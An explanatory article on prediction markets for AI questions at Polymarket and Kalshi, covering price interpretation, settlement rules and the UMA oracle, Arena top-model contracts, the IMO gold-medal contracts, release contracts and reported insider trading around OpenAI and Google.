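# Prediction markets on AI at Polymarket and Kalshi

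## How the markets work and which AI questions they list

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so people read its price as the event's probability. A price of 62 cents suggests a chance of about 62%. The two largest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, became famous during the 2024 US presidential election. Both also list questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the top model at the end of the month or whether a laboratory will announce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

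The theory behind prediction markets is much older than Polymarket and Kalshi. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner could, and in 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to judge whether policies deliver what they promise. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) retells this history and examines whether today's markets live up to the theory. Its writer used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading, and now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, which is relevant when weighing the essay's criticisms of the betting sites.

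### What a price means

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Google has the top-ranked AI model on the last day of the month. The highest price any buyer offers (the bid) is 61 cents, and the lowest price any seller will accept (the ask) is 63 cents. Someone who buys at 63 cents gains 37 cents if Google comes first and loses the 63 cents if it doesn't. The trader on the other side puts up the remaining 37 cents, and whoever is right collects the dollar. Either trader can sell early if the price moves. The exchange matches the two sides and may charge a fee. *Investors are betting big on ‘prediction markets’ Kalshi and Polymarket* (Roberts, 2025) reports that Kalshi's fee was around 1% in September 2025.

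The midpoint of the bid and ask, here 62 cents, is usually taken as the implied probability. A contract that pays $1 with probability *p* is worth *p* dollars on average. A trader who puts Google's chance at 75% therefore expects to make 12 cents on every contract bought at 63, and has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 75 cents or the money runs out. A trader who puts it at 50% expects to make 11 cents on every contract sold at 61. The price settles where buying and selling balance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, makes the same argument. Its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule from June, contrasts such prices with sports gambling, where the betting company typically controls the odds.

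A contract's price is only a rough measure of what traders believe, though. If the bid were 45 cents and the ask 79, the midpoint would still be 62, but it would be close to a guess, because a trader who believed any figure between 45% and 79% would have no reason to accept either offer. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen by a deadline a year away earns only 3 cents, about 3%, by buying "No" at 97 cents. A savings account may do as well unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, so "Yes" can stay at 3 cents even when hardly anybody expects the event. The price also depends on how much money each trader bets, so one confident trader with a large account can affect it more than a hundred cautious ones.

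How would anyone know whether such prices are any good? No single outcome can settle it, because a 62% forecast allows for both results. One test is calibration: of all the events priced at 70%, about 70% should happen. The other common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. For the Google contract at 62%:

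- if Google comes first, the score is (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144;
- if it does not, the score is (0.62 − 0)² = 0.384.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but have different Brier scores. If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives 50 of the events a 90% chance, of which 45 happen, and the other 50 a 10% chance, of which 5 happen. That forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09, because the score rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it can mislead when used to compare sites that list different questions.

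### Four platforms

Shayne Coplan started Polymarket in 2020 as a blockchain-based market where customers trade with cryptocurrency. In 2022 it settled federal charges that it had operated an unregistered derivatives market, and it moved offshore, though Americans kept finding ways to use it. It returned to the US legally at the end of 2025 by buying QCEX, a licensed derivatives exchange. Polymarket now has two exchanges, as Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) explains: an international one that still uses cryptocurrency, and a US one that takes dollars, is regulated by the CFTC and offers far fewer contracts.

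Kalshi opened in July 2021 and has built its business on being the regulated exchange. Its founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, came to forecasting through mathematics degrees at MIT and still run the company. Kalshi takes dollars and lists its contracts under CFTC rules, but in September 2024 it won a lawsuit against the CFTC over which events it could offer.

Metaculus has no trading. Its users state probabilities, and the site combines them into a crowd forecast and scores users once the answer is known. Manifold looks like a market but uses play money, and anyone can post a question about AI there. Kalshi and Polymarket choose which questions to list, and they have a business reason to prefer questions that people enjoy betting on.

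The legal position of the real-money sites remained unsettled in late 2026. The CFTC claims exclusive authority over them, while many states regard Kalshi's sports contracts as gambling; three federal appeals courts have split two to one on the matter, petitions are before the Supreme Court, and in October Utah charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). On 4 December the CFTC approved its final rule on contracts that involve sensitive activities, including gaming, war and terrorism (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). A question about the best AI model does not, on its face, involve any of these activities, and the dispute between the states and the CFTC is over sports contracts.

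### Who decides what happened

A contract pays out according to its settlement, the decision on whether the event occurred. Its written rules specify a settlement source (a website, an official body or a kind of news reporting) and how to treat awkward cases. Traders are therefore betting on how somebody will apply those rules, and Polymarket and Kalshi give that job to very different people.

Kalshi decides the outcomes of its own markets. After a contract expires, staff take the information from the named source, apply the rules and declare the result, usually within one to twelve hours, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Traders can ask for a settlement but cannot force one. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes a committee of Kalshi's board that can make binding decisions on unclear or disputed outcomes.

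Staff can be very literal when they settle a market. Kalshi ran a contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience. Its rules called for settlement when a major news outlet published the figure. The *New York Times* published one within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out based on the first figure. Scott Alexander's column on prediction markets, *Mantic Monday* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this and several other cases in which people forecast events correctly but lost because of how the contract was worded.

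Polymarket hands the decision to strangers. Its international exchange uses the UMA oracle, a voting system run by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Polymarket's documentation sets out the steps:

1. Anyone may propose an outcome by putting down a bond, typically $750. A correct, undisputed proposal earns the bond back plus a reward, while a wrong or premature one forfeits it.
2. For two hours anyone may dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the contract settles.
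3. A dispute opens a second round with a new proposal. If that one stands, the contract settles.
4. A second dispute sends the matter to UMA holders. They have 24 to 48 hours of debate on the chat service Discord, then a vote that takes about another 48.

A disputed settlement takes four to six days in all. Voters choose among No, Yes, "unknown" (a 50-50 result) and "too early", according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*.

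UMA takes staked cryptocurrency from voters on the losing side and gives it to those on the winning side. A voter who has read the rules and thinks Yes is correct, but who expects most others to choose No, will probably lose money by voting Yes and earn some by voting No. Her own reading of the rules helps her earn money only by helping her predict how others will read them. Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper competition in which the prize goes to whoever picks the faces that most other entrants pick.

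Alexander defends the system by arguing that the true answer is usually the easiest one for strangers to converge on. If someone buys up UMA to force a false result, honest voters who trust one another to turn out can take the attacker's stake. UMA holders also have a longer-term interest in accuracy, because their tokens lose value if people stop trusting the oracle. These incentives work well when the answer is obvious. But a contract reaches a vote only after two disputes, so the votes that matter most tend to be on questions without an obvious answer, where voters need some other signal to coordinate on.

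Polymarket can publish a clarification, under the heading "Additional context", after trading has begun. According to the documentation, the clarification is advice that voters should consider, and it cannot change the basic intent of the question. Every voter can see it and knows that the others can too, so it is the safest guess about how the majority will vote. Alexander finds that voters almost always follow it.

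A 2025 case shows how much the note influences votes and how the system behaves without it. Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In February, UMA voters decided that an apparent agreement did not count. In March, according to Alexander, a group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few voters were paying attention, then argued again that the February agreement justified a Yes. A Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes left, which was too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to Yes, apparently to preserve its record of voters following its recommendations, and the final vote was 99% for Yes.

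Alexander considers this the only true failure of the oracle he knows of, and Polymarket settles roughly a thousand markets a month. He attributes most other complaints to ambiguous rules. That is probably fair as a base rate, but it is less reassuring for AI questions, because terms like "best model" and "AGI" are open to dispute.

### The AI contracts

Most AI contracts are one of five types. Top-model contracts are bets on which company will lead a ranking on a given date, nearly always Arena, a public leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of AI answers. Release contracts are bets on whether a named model will come out by a deadline, and some employees know more about this than most traders. Milestone contracts cover achievements such as a gold medal in mathematics. AGI contracts depend on whether a company announces that it has achieved AGI, whether or not the claim is true.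 Regulation contracts cover whether a law will pass. A few others concern the companies themselves, such as whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would receive an equity stake in 2025.

Some contracts give more information together than separately. If a contract on a model's release by the end of March trades at 30 cents and one on its release by the end of June trades at 55 cents, the difference implies a 25% chance of a release between April and June. In a market on which company will have the top model, with one contract per company and exactly one winner, the prices should add up to about $1.

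Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, reported that AI trading across Kalshi, Polymarket and similar sites had surged to around $20 million in August 2025. He described a growing group of bettors who made hundreds of AI trades a week. One of them, 27-year-old day trader Foster McCoy, had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since January and made $170,000. If most of his trading was on AI, he accounted for a noticeable share of the market.

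The *Asterisk* essay studies contracts from January 2024 to March 2026 and finds only $25 million in volume on top-model questions, barely more than Raab's total for one month. The two figures need not contradict each other, because Raab counted every kind of AI contract and more sites, while the essay first filtered out whole categories that its writer judged useless. Volume is also an unreliable measure because, as Roberts notes, some Polymarket traders have inflated it by taking both sides of their own bets, a practice known as wash trading.

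By either measure, AI is a small part of the trading. A single question about whether the United States would ban TikTok drew $145 million, nearly six times the essay's figure for all top-model contracts. Kalshi's customers bet an average of $19 million a day in September 2025, so a month of AI trading on every site came to about one ordinary day on Kalshi. Alexander put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume in January 2026, against 37% of Polymarket's, and the *Asterisk* essay puts sport's share at Kalshi at roughly 90%. The two companies' combined volume rose from $9.75 billion in October 2025 to $26.6 billion by July 2026, according to the Associated Press, with about two-thirds of it on Kalshi. Little of that money affects how carefully traders price AI contracts.

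## Contracts settled by a named source: the top-model leaderboard and the mathematics gold medal

Top-model contracts look like the easiest AI contracts to settle. At a fixed time, someone checks which model is in first place on Arena's website and pays the winners. A price of 97 cents on Google is therefore a forecast of Arena's ranking, and what a reader can learn about AI from it depends on how models reach first place.

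### How Arena ranks models

A visitor to Arena types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena gives every model a score, chosen so that the gap between two scores matches how often voters prefer one model to the other. The standard Elo formula, which comes from chess, turns the gap into a probability. For models with scores A and B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

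DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard on 24 November 2026 with 1,539 points. Two other Google models followed, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. Carbon's 11-point lead over Argon implies that voters would pick it in about 51.6% of direct comparisons, leaving ties aside (1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400))). No single user would notice that difference, and it would take roughly 3,800 such votes to tell it from a coin toss with 95% confidence.

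Because the scores are estimates, Arena puts a margin of error around each one. Kalshi uses a ranking called Rank (UB), in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose ranges are entirely above its own. If Carbon and Argon each had a margin of six points, their ranges would be 1,533 to 1,545 and 1,522 to 1,534. These ranges overlap, so both models would hold rank 1.

Voters tend to like long answers with headings, lists and bold type. Arena also has a setting called style control, which estimates how much those features affect votes and removes that effect from the scores. This lowers models that win partly by writing more, and it can change which model comes first.

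The main contracts on both platforms use the leaderboard with style control off, but visitors first see it with style control on. Polymarket ran a separate contract for November 2025 with style control on, and its rules, which Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November* reproduces, describe that setting as the default. Robinhood's *Top AI this week* (2026), a listing for a weekly contract, reminds customers to tick "Remove Style Control" before checking the rankings. The formal terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* do not mention style control.

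### A misread leaderboard in August 2025

The difference between the two settings probably cost some traders money when OpenAI released GPT-5. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 with high levels of reasoning ranked first in every category on Arena. This seemed to favour traders who had bet on OpenAI to have the best model at the end of August.

Foster McCoy, the day trader from the previous section, noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. According to Raab, he put $4,500 on Google's Gemini, waited a few hours for others to reach the same view and cashed out with $10,000 in winnings. If the $10,000 was all profit, the price of his contracts more than tripled. Since each contract pays at most $1, he would have paid less than about 31 cents for each.

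Style control is the most likely explanation for the misreading. Polymarket's rule for that month, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August*, used the highest score with style control off, and Google finished the month first on that measure. Traders who saw GPT-5 on top of Arena's default page were looking at the wrong list. McCoy only had to read the rules; he didn't need to know more about GPT-5 than those traders did. For those few hours, the price mostly reflected how many other people hadn't read the rules.

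### One leaderboard, two settlements

Kalshi and Polymarket settle their contracts from the same leaderboard, but Kalshi's monthly contracts each name a model, while Polymarket's each name a company. If one Google model, Neon, overtook another, Carbon, a Polymarket trader who held Google would still win, but a Kalshi trader who held Carbon would lose. Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon, so a new leader that appeared at 11 a.m. could affect only Polymarket's result.

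The two platforms also break ties differently, but this can change the outcome only when two models share the highest score. Both platforms look at rank first and then at score, and the model with the highest score always holds rank 1 because no other model's range can lie entirely above its own. If a Google model and an Anthropic model both led with a score of 1,539, Kalshi would pay on the one with more votes or, if the votes were equal, the one released earlier. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, the unrounded scores would decide or, if those were equal too, the alphabetical order of the companies' names.

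Other contracts are much stricter about ties. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* lists a contract on which every option lost if two models tied on Rank (UB). Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if a company has the top model on any day before a deadline, but a tie for first place does not count. So two contracts with nearly the same title can have very different chances of paying.

The monthly results from August 2025 to October 2026, as DeFi Rate compiled them from the platforms' data, were:

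| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume ($m) | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume ($m) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Aug 2025 | Google | 7.50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 |
| Sep 2025 | Google | 2.92 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 |
| Oct 2025 | Google | 4.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 |
| Nov 2025 | Google | 7.48 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 |
| Dec 2025 | Google | 36.33 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 |
| Jan 2026 | Google | 28.97 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54 |
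| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | 22.46 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.23 |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | 16.22 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.56 |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | 21.09 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 1.41 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 11.88 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.90 |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | 22.32 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.06 |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | 8.23 | None of those listed | 1.69 |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | 3.27 | Claude Opus 5 Max | 0.16 |
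| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | 4.24 | None of those listed | 0.25 |
| Oct 2026 | Google | 4.24 | None of those listed | 0.10 |

In July, September and October 2026, every model on Kalshi's list lost. Anthropic won on Polymarket in July, so a Kalshi trader could have picked the right company and still lost on every Claude model available. Because a model without a contract can win, Kalshi's prices for the listed models need not add up to $1, and adding the prices of the Claude contracts does not give Anthropic's chance of coming first.

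First place changed hands only twice in those 15 months. A bettor who always picked the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14 on Polymarket. A high price on the current leader is therefore little evidence of forecasting skill, even when that leader wins. February and October 2026, when the lead changed, are the months that test the market's forecasts.

Comparing volumes between months on one platform is safer than comparing totals from different sources. DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its $1 face value, so one that sold for 2 cents adds a full dollar, while the Polymarket figures are the totals that the platform reports. Polymarket's figures for August 2025 to March 2026 alone add up to about $127 million, five times the *Asterisk* essay's total for top-model questions over a longer period. On Polymarket, monthly volume fell by about 90% between December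 2025 and August 2026.

On 24 November 2026, six days before that month's contract was due to settle, Polymarket traders put Google's chance of having the top model at 97.25% and Anthropic's at 1.45%. Carbon's small lead over Argon didn't affect Google's chance, because Google owned both models, as well as Neon. Google's chance depended on Carbon's lead over the best model from any other company.

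### What first place measures

Arena's critics object that votes record which answer people liked, not necessarily which was correct. Few voters will check a proof or run a long program, and a confident or flattering reply may beat a correct one. Arena's developers answer that they aim to measure what people prefer in everyday use, and that style control removes some of the bias. This is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but it does little to defend the main betting contracts, which use the ranking with style control off.

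Companies can also influence their own position. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena and release only the best performer. They also received much more of Arena's voting data, which they could use to train models that suit its voters. Picking the best of many versions raises a company's score even when the versions are equally good. If the scores of ten identical versions varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would be nearly 8 points too high on average, a large error on a leaderboard where 11 points separate first place from second. Arena disputed the paper's conclusions, replying that any developer may submit models for testing and that it publishes scores only for the models that companies release.

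So a top-model price is good evidence about who will lead a popularity ranking on a certain day. It is weaker evidence about which company has the most capable model, and it does not show how far ahead the leader is. CSET noted that GPT-5 took several first places but beat its rivals by only a few percentage points on most tests.

### The gold medal that didn't count

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. According to AFP (2025), Dolinar cautioned that the organisers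 could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether humans had helped.

Polymarket's contract "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?" attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. The late trades listed on Polymarket were at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No, so traders had no real doubt that it would settle as No. Anyone who went by the title would have expected Yes to rise to nearly $1 after July.

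Under the first sentence of the rule, the contract would settle as Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad". But the rule then named two settlement sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and based settlement on whether either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Both set conditions that go well beyond a gold-level score.

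The IMO Grand Challenge began as a proposal from researchers who work on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The draft rules required the AI to write proofs in Lean that could each be checked within ten minutes, and they allowed no partial credit. The AI also had to be open-source, easy to reproduce, and released before the first day of the contest.

The AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in 2023, offers $5 million to the first AI that performs at gold standard in a competition the organisers have approved. Winners must also have shared their work publicly.

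OpenAI and Google had written their proofs in ordinary language and kept their models closed. The closed models alone ruled out both awards. Thaman (2025) made this point about Google on the day of its announcement, in *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread on the Lean community's chat site. Some people in the thread wanted the Grand Challenge to relax its rules. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on its committee, replied that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand proof-checking software and open-source methods. Another company, Harmonic, had produced formal proofs of the same five problems, but these would not have qualified without an open-source release before the contest.

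It isn't clear that anyone could still declare a winner of the Grand Challenge. One participant in the thread described it as "sort of dead", and Buzzard had already suggested that it was inactive in an exchange with Rute (Rute and Buzzard, 2023). Half of the contract's settlement procedure may have depended on a committee that had stopped work.

Kalshi's version had the same problem. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) records that Kalshi certified the contract with the agency in March 2024 under the title "Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad before date?" Under the binding terms in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, the contract pays only if an AI wins the Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize, but the summary that customers saw on Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* described a gold medal at the Olympiad. Polymarket's 2024 contract, *Will an AI win the $5 million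 AI Math Olympiad Prize*, was clearer. It named the prize in its title and explained that the AI had to be publicly shared.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who disagreed about how fast the field would move, exchanged predictions about the Olympiad, which Christiano recorded in February 2022. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. When Yudkowsky noticed the Grand Challenge's open-source condition, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could lead to a No even if the capability existed, and he restated his forecast to cover only capability. Manifold's question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records the exchange and was to settle as Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

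Other Manifold users wrote different rules for the same contest. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* accepted proofs in ordinary language from closed models, provided that reliable publications reported the result within a month. The July results appear to fit those terms. Manifold's stricter *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some members of the public be able to run the AI themselves, and it settled as No on 29 July. That answer was open to argument, because a UCLA professor reported a gold-level performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, without any extra training.

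Before the contest, a commenter on Manifold pointed out that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold stood at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money contracts required an open-source AI. The two prices are compatible if the price of Yes is split into two parts:

price of Yes ≈ P(an AI reaches gold standard) × P(the contract pays, if one does)

If 70% was a fair estimate of the chance of a gold-level score, a price of 30 cents implied about a 43% chance (0.30 / 0.70) that such a score would also satisfy the rules. Someone who read the price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have greatly underestimated that ability.

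Readers would not have learned much about AI progress from a Yes either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already handle, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. On a difficulty scale that runs up to about 50, the five scored 25 or less and the sixth scored 50. The set had almost no problems in between, where a correct solution would have been evidence of a new ability.

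### The 2026 repeat

Polymarket listed the question again for 2026 under the same rule, and in June, before the contest, Yes was selling for 82 cents. That price makes sense only if traders thought a gold-level score had at least an 82% chance of satisfying the rules, even though the same wording had left the 2025 contract at a tenth of a cent. Trading was thin, with only $6,000 in volume from 99 traders. In the last week of trades listed on Polymarket, one account took the No side of almost every trade, for less than $4 each time.

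The AI results in July exceeded the standard for gold. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had solved all six problems for a perfect 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Even so, the price of Yes fell, and by August it was between 15 and 22 cents, with total volume still only about $10,000.

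A commentary on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* attributes the low price to the lack of any formal AI entry in the contest, which is open only to school students under 20. If formal entry were required, no AI could ever win, and Yes would be worth nothing. The conditions set by the two named sources are slightly less restrictive. RedNote promised to make its model open-source "in the near future", which is too late for the Grand Challenge's draft rules but might help with the AIMO Prize. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes tests in which an open-weights model from the Chinese company DeepSeek also reached the gold cutoff of 29 points. Neither result counts as winning an AIMO-approved competition. Buyers at 15 to 22 cents were betting that the organisers would make an award by 31 December, or that UMA voters would go by the contract's title if the outcome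 was disputed.

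## Contracts on launches and laws, and the evidence of insider trading

An AI company chooses its own launch dates, so some of its employees know how a release contract will settle before the public does. If they break their employer's rules by trading on that knowledge, the price may reflect it.

### GPT-5 and the meaning of "released"

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Polymarket had a contract on whether the model would be available to the general public by 10 August, and 1,481 people traded about $3 million on it, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's rules and trades.

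The rules defined both "GPT-5" and "released". Any product called GPT-5 would count, and so would one that people recognised as the successor to GPT-4, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3. A GPT-4.5 would not count. An open beta, or a waiting list that anybody could join, qualified as a release, but a closed beta didn't. Otherwise the market could have resolved to Yes as soon as OpenAI let a few outside testers try the model.

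Polymarket ran into this problem when traders bet more than $59 million on whether it would launch its own US platform before the end of 2025. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that made it "live". The question went to a blockchain vote, as Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports.

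A few days before the GPT-5 launch, traders put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75%. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025) attributes the rise in the odds to press leaks, Sam Altman's posts on X and his appearance on a podcast. It also mentions speculation that insiders were behind some large purchases from new accounts. Someone who bought at 75 cents made a one-third return within a week. The contract concerned only the release date, so its price didn't measure how good GPT-5 would be.

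Launch dates can matter in other markets too. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the winner on Kalshi. Anyone who knew the launch date early had good reason to sell contracts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same knowledge was worth less on Polymarket, where a bet on Google covered both models.

### The DeepSeek model that didn't arrive

DeepSeek surprised the AI industry in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. Traders soon bet on when its successor, R2, would be released. Polymarket's contracts for a release by 30 April and by 30 June both settled as No. Struct reports that the first drew $216,000 from 614 traders and the second drew $49,000.

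DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May but had persistent trouble training it on Huawei's chips, according to a Financial Times report that Investing.com summarised in *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). In August it instead released V3.1, an update to its other main line of models (Goldman, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, 2025). V3.1 had a reasoning mode, as The Decoder noted, so it included a feature associated with the R models.

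V3.1 came too late for either contract, and it wouldn't have counted anyway, because the rules required the next major release in the R series or a clear successor to R1. They also excluded intermediate versions such as an "R1.5". A trader who correctly expected DeepSeek to offer a new reasoning model soon could still have lost by betting on R2. The low price of Yes partly reflected what traders expected DeepSeek to call its next model.

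The forecast also had very little money behind it. One of the last trades in the June contract was an $8.26 purchase of Yes at 8.1 cents, and the market's "8% chance" at that moment rested on that bet.

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released what it called a preview of V4. Polymarket's rules excluded previews unless DeepSeek positioned them as its new flagship model, and Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported three rounds of disputes in the UMA oracle over whether this one qualified. Only 76 people traded the contract for 24 April. Its late trades were at 99.9 cents for Yes, according to Struct, so traders ended up almost certain that the preview qualified.

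### How a leak moved the price of GPT-5.5

On 22 April 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, saw GPT-5.5 and several other unreleased models in its model menu. OpenAI had apparently shown them an internal menu by accident, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, and Altman was hinting at a launch the next day. The price of Polymarket's contract for a release by 23 April reached 93%, up from 64% a week earlier, according to *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI released the model on the 23rd.

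That change took the odds from about 1.8 to 1 to about 13 to 1. By Bayes' rule, traders treated the week's news as roughly seven times as likely if a launch was due by the 23rd as if it wasn't. That ratio seems reasonable for a product's name on a menu and a hint from the chief executive. Both clues were public, so a trader could profit from them without inside information from OpenAI.

The contract for 30 April rose too, from 89% to 98.9%. The implied chance of a launch in the last week of April, which is the gap between the two contracts' prices, fell from 25% to about 6%. Traders had already expected GPT-5.5 that month, and they mostly learned which week it would launch.

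Small price moves in such a market mean much less. Only about $75,000 had changed hands on the 23 April contract, and Miller estimates that $930 was enough to shift its price by five points. Under the rules for an earlier deadline, which Struct reproduces, a GPT-5.6 or a small, cheap variant would have counted as GPT-5.5, but a GPT-6 would not, so Yes bets would have lost if OpenAI had skipped straight to GPT-6.

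### Suspicious trades around OpenAI

Polymarket's international exchange records every trade on a public blockchain, under wallet addresses instead of names. Anyone can see that a wallet created yesterday bet $20,000 on a product launch, but not who owns the wallet.

The financial data company Unusual Whales searched these records for bets on OpenAI that looked like insider trading. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets since March 2023, based on factors including account age, trading history and bet size. The positions concerned launches such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, as well as Altman's job. Wired published the findings, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* excerpts. Two days after OpenAI removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet on his return, made over $16,000 and never traded from it again.

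The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

This is suspicious, but it has other possible explanations. The browser was no secret, and in August traders had put the chance of a launch that year at 74%. A strong rumour could have brought in 13 new customers, or one person could have opened all 13 wallets. The published figures also leave out how many similar wallets bet on the wrong outcome, so readers can't tell how often the method flags people who were merely lucky.

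Luck can explain some winning long shots. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that 14% of long-shot bets, defined as bets of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less, won. A search through hundreds of such bets will therefore turn up dozens of impressive wins. Thirteen independent long shots would almost never all win by chance, but if one person owned all 13 wallets, or their owners followed the same rumour, the bets amount to a single guess. The browser bets may not have been long shots, since the published total doesn't include the prices paid.

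The evidence of insider trading on GPT-5.2 is weaker. The Information reported that in the week before the model's release on 11 December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, and four of them made over $13,000 in total. That is about $3,300 each, a small sum for an OpenAI employee to risk their job over.

At least one employee did take that risk. In early 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed someone who, according to its applications chief Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company did not disclose the person's name or trades. The dismissal is good evidence that insider trading on OpenAI has happened, but it doesn't connect the employee to any of the 77 positions.

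A well-timed bet can also come from diligent research. Twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, a large Polymarket bet on María Corina Machado raised her price from 4% to 73%. She won, and many people suspected a leak from the committee. But according to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, an interview with someone who claimed to be the trader indicated that the trader had probably found a draft of the announcement in an unlisted part of the Nobel website.

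### The Google employee

US prosecutors have much stronger evidence in a case they brought in May 2026, because they can compare trades with an employee's use of company data. They charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner and soon afterwards bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million.

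The bets in the charges were on 25 outcomes of Year in Search, Google's annual list of popular searches, not on Gemini, according to Hively (2026), in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*. Polymarket customers could bet, for example, on who would be the most searched person of the year. Alexander had noted the account's implausibly good record on Google questions before anyone knew who owned it.

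A profit of $1.2 million on $2.75 million is a return of about 44%. If every bet won and he held them all until settlement, he paid an average of about 70 cents per contract. A search for lucky long shots would have missed many bets at such prices. An outside trader, the blockchain engineer Haeju Jeong, first noticed the account's trades and posted about them on X.

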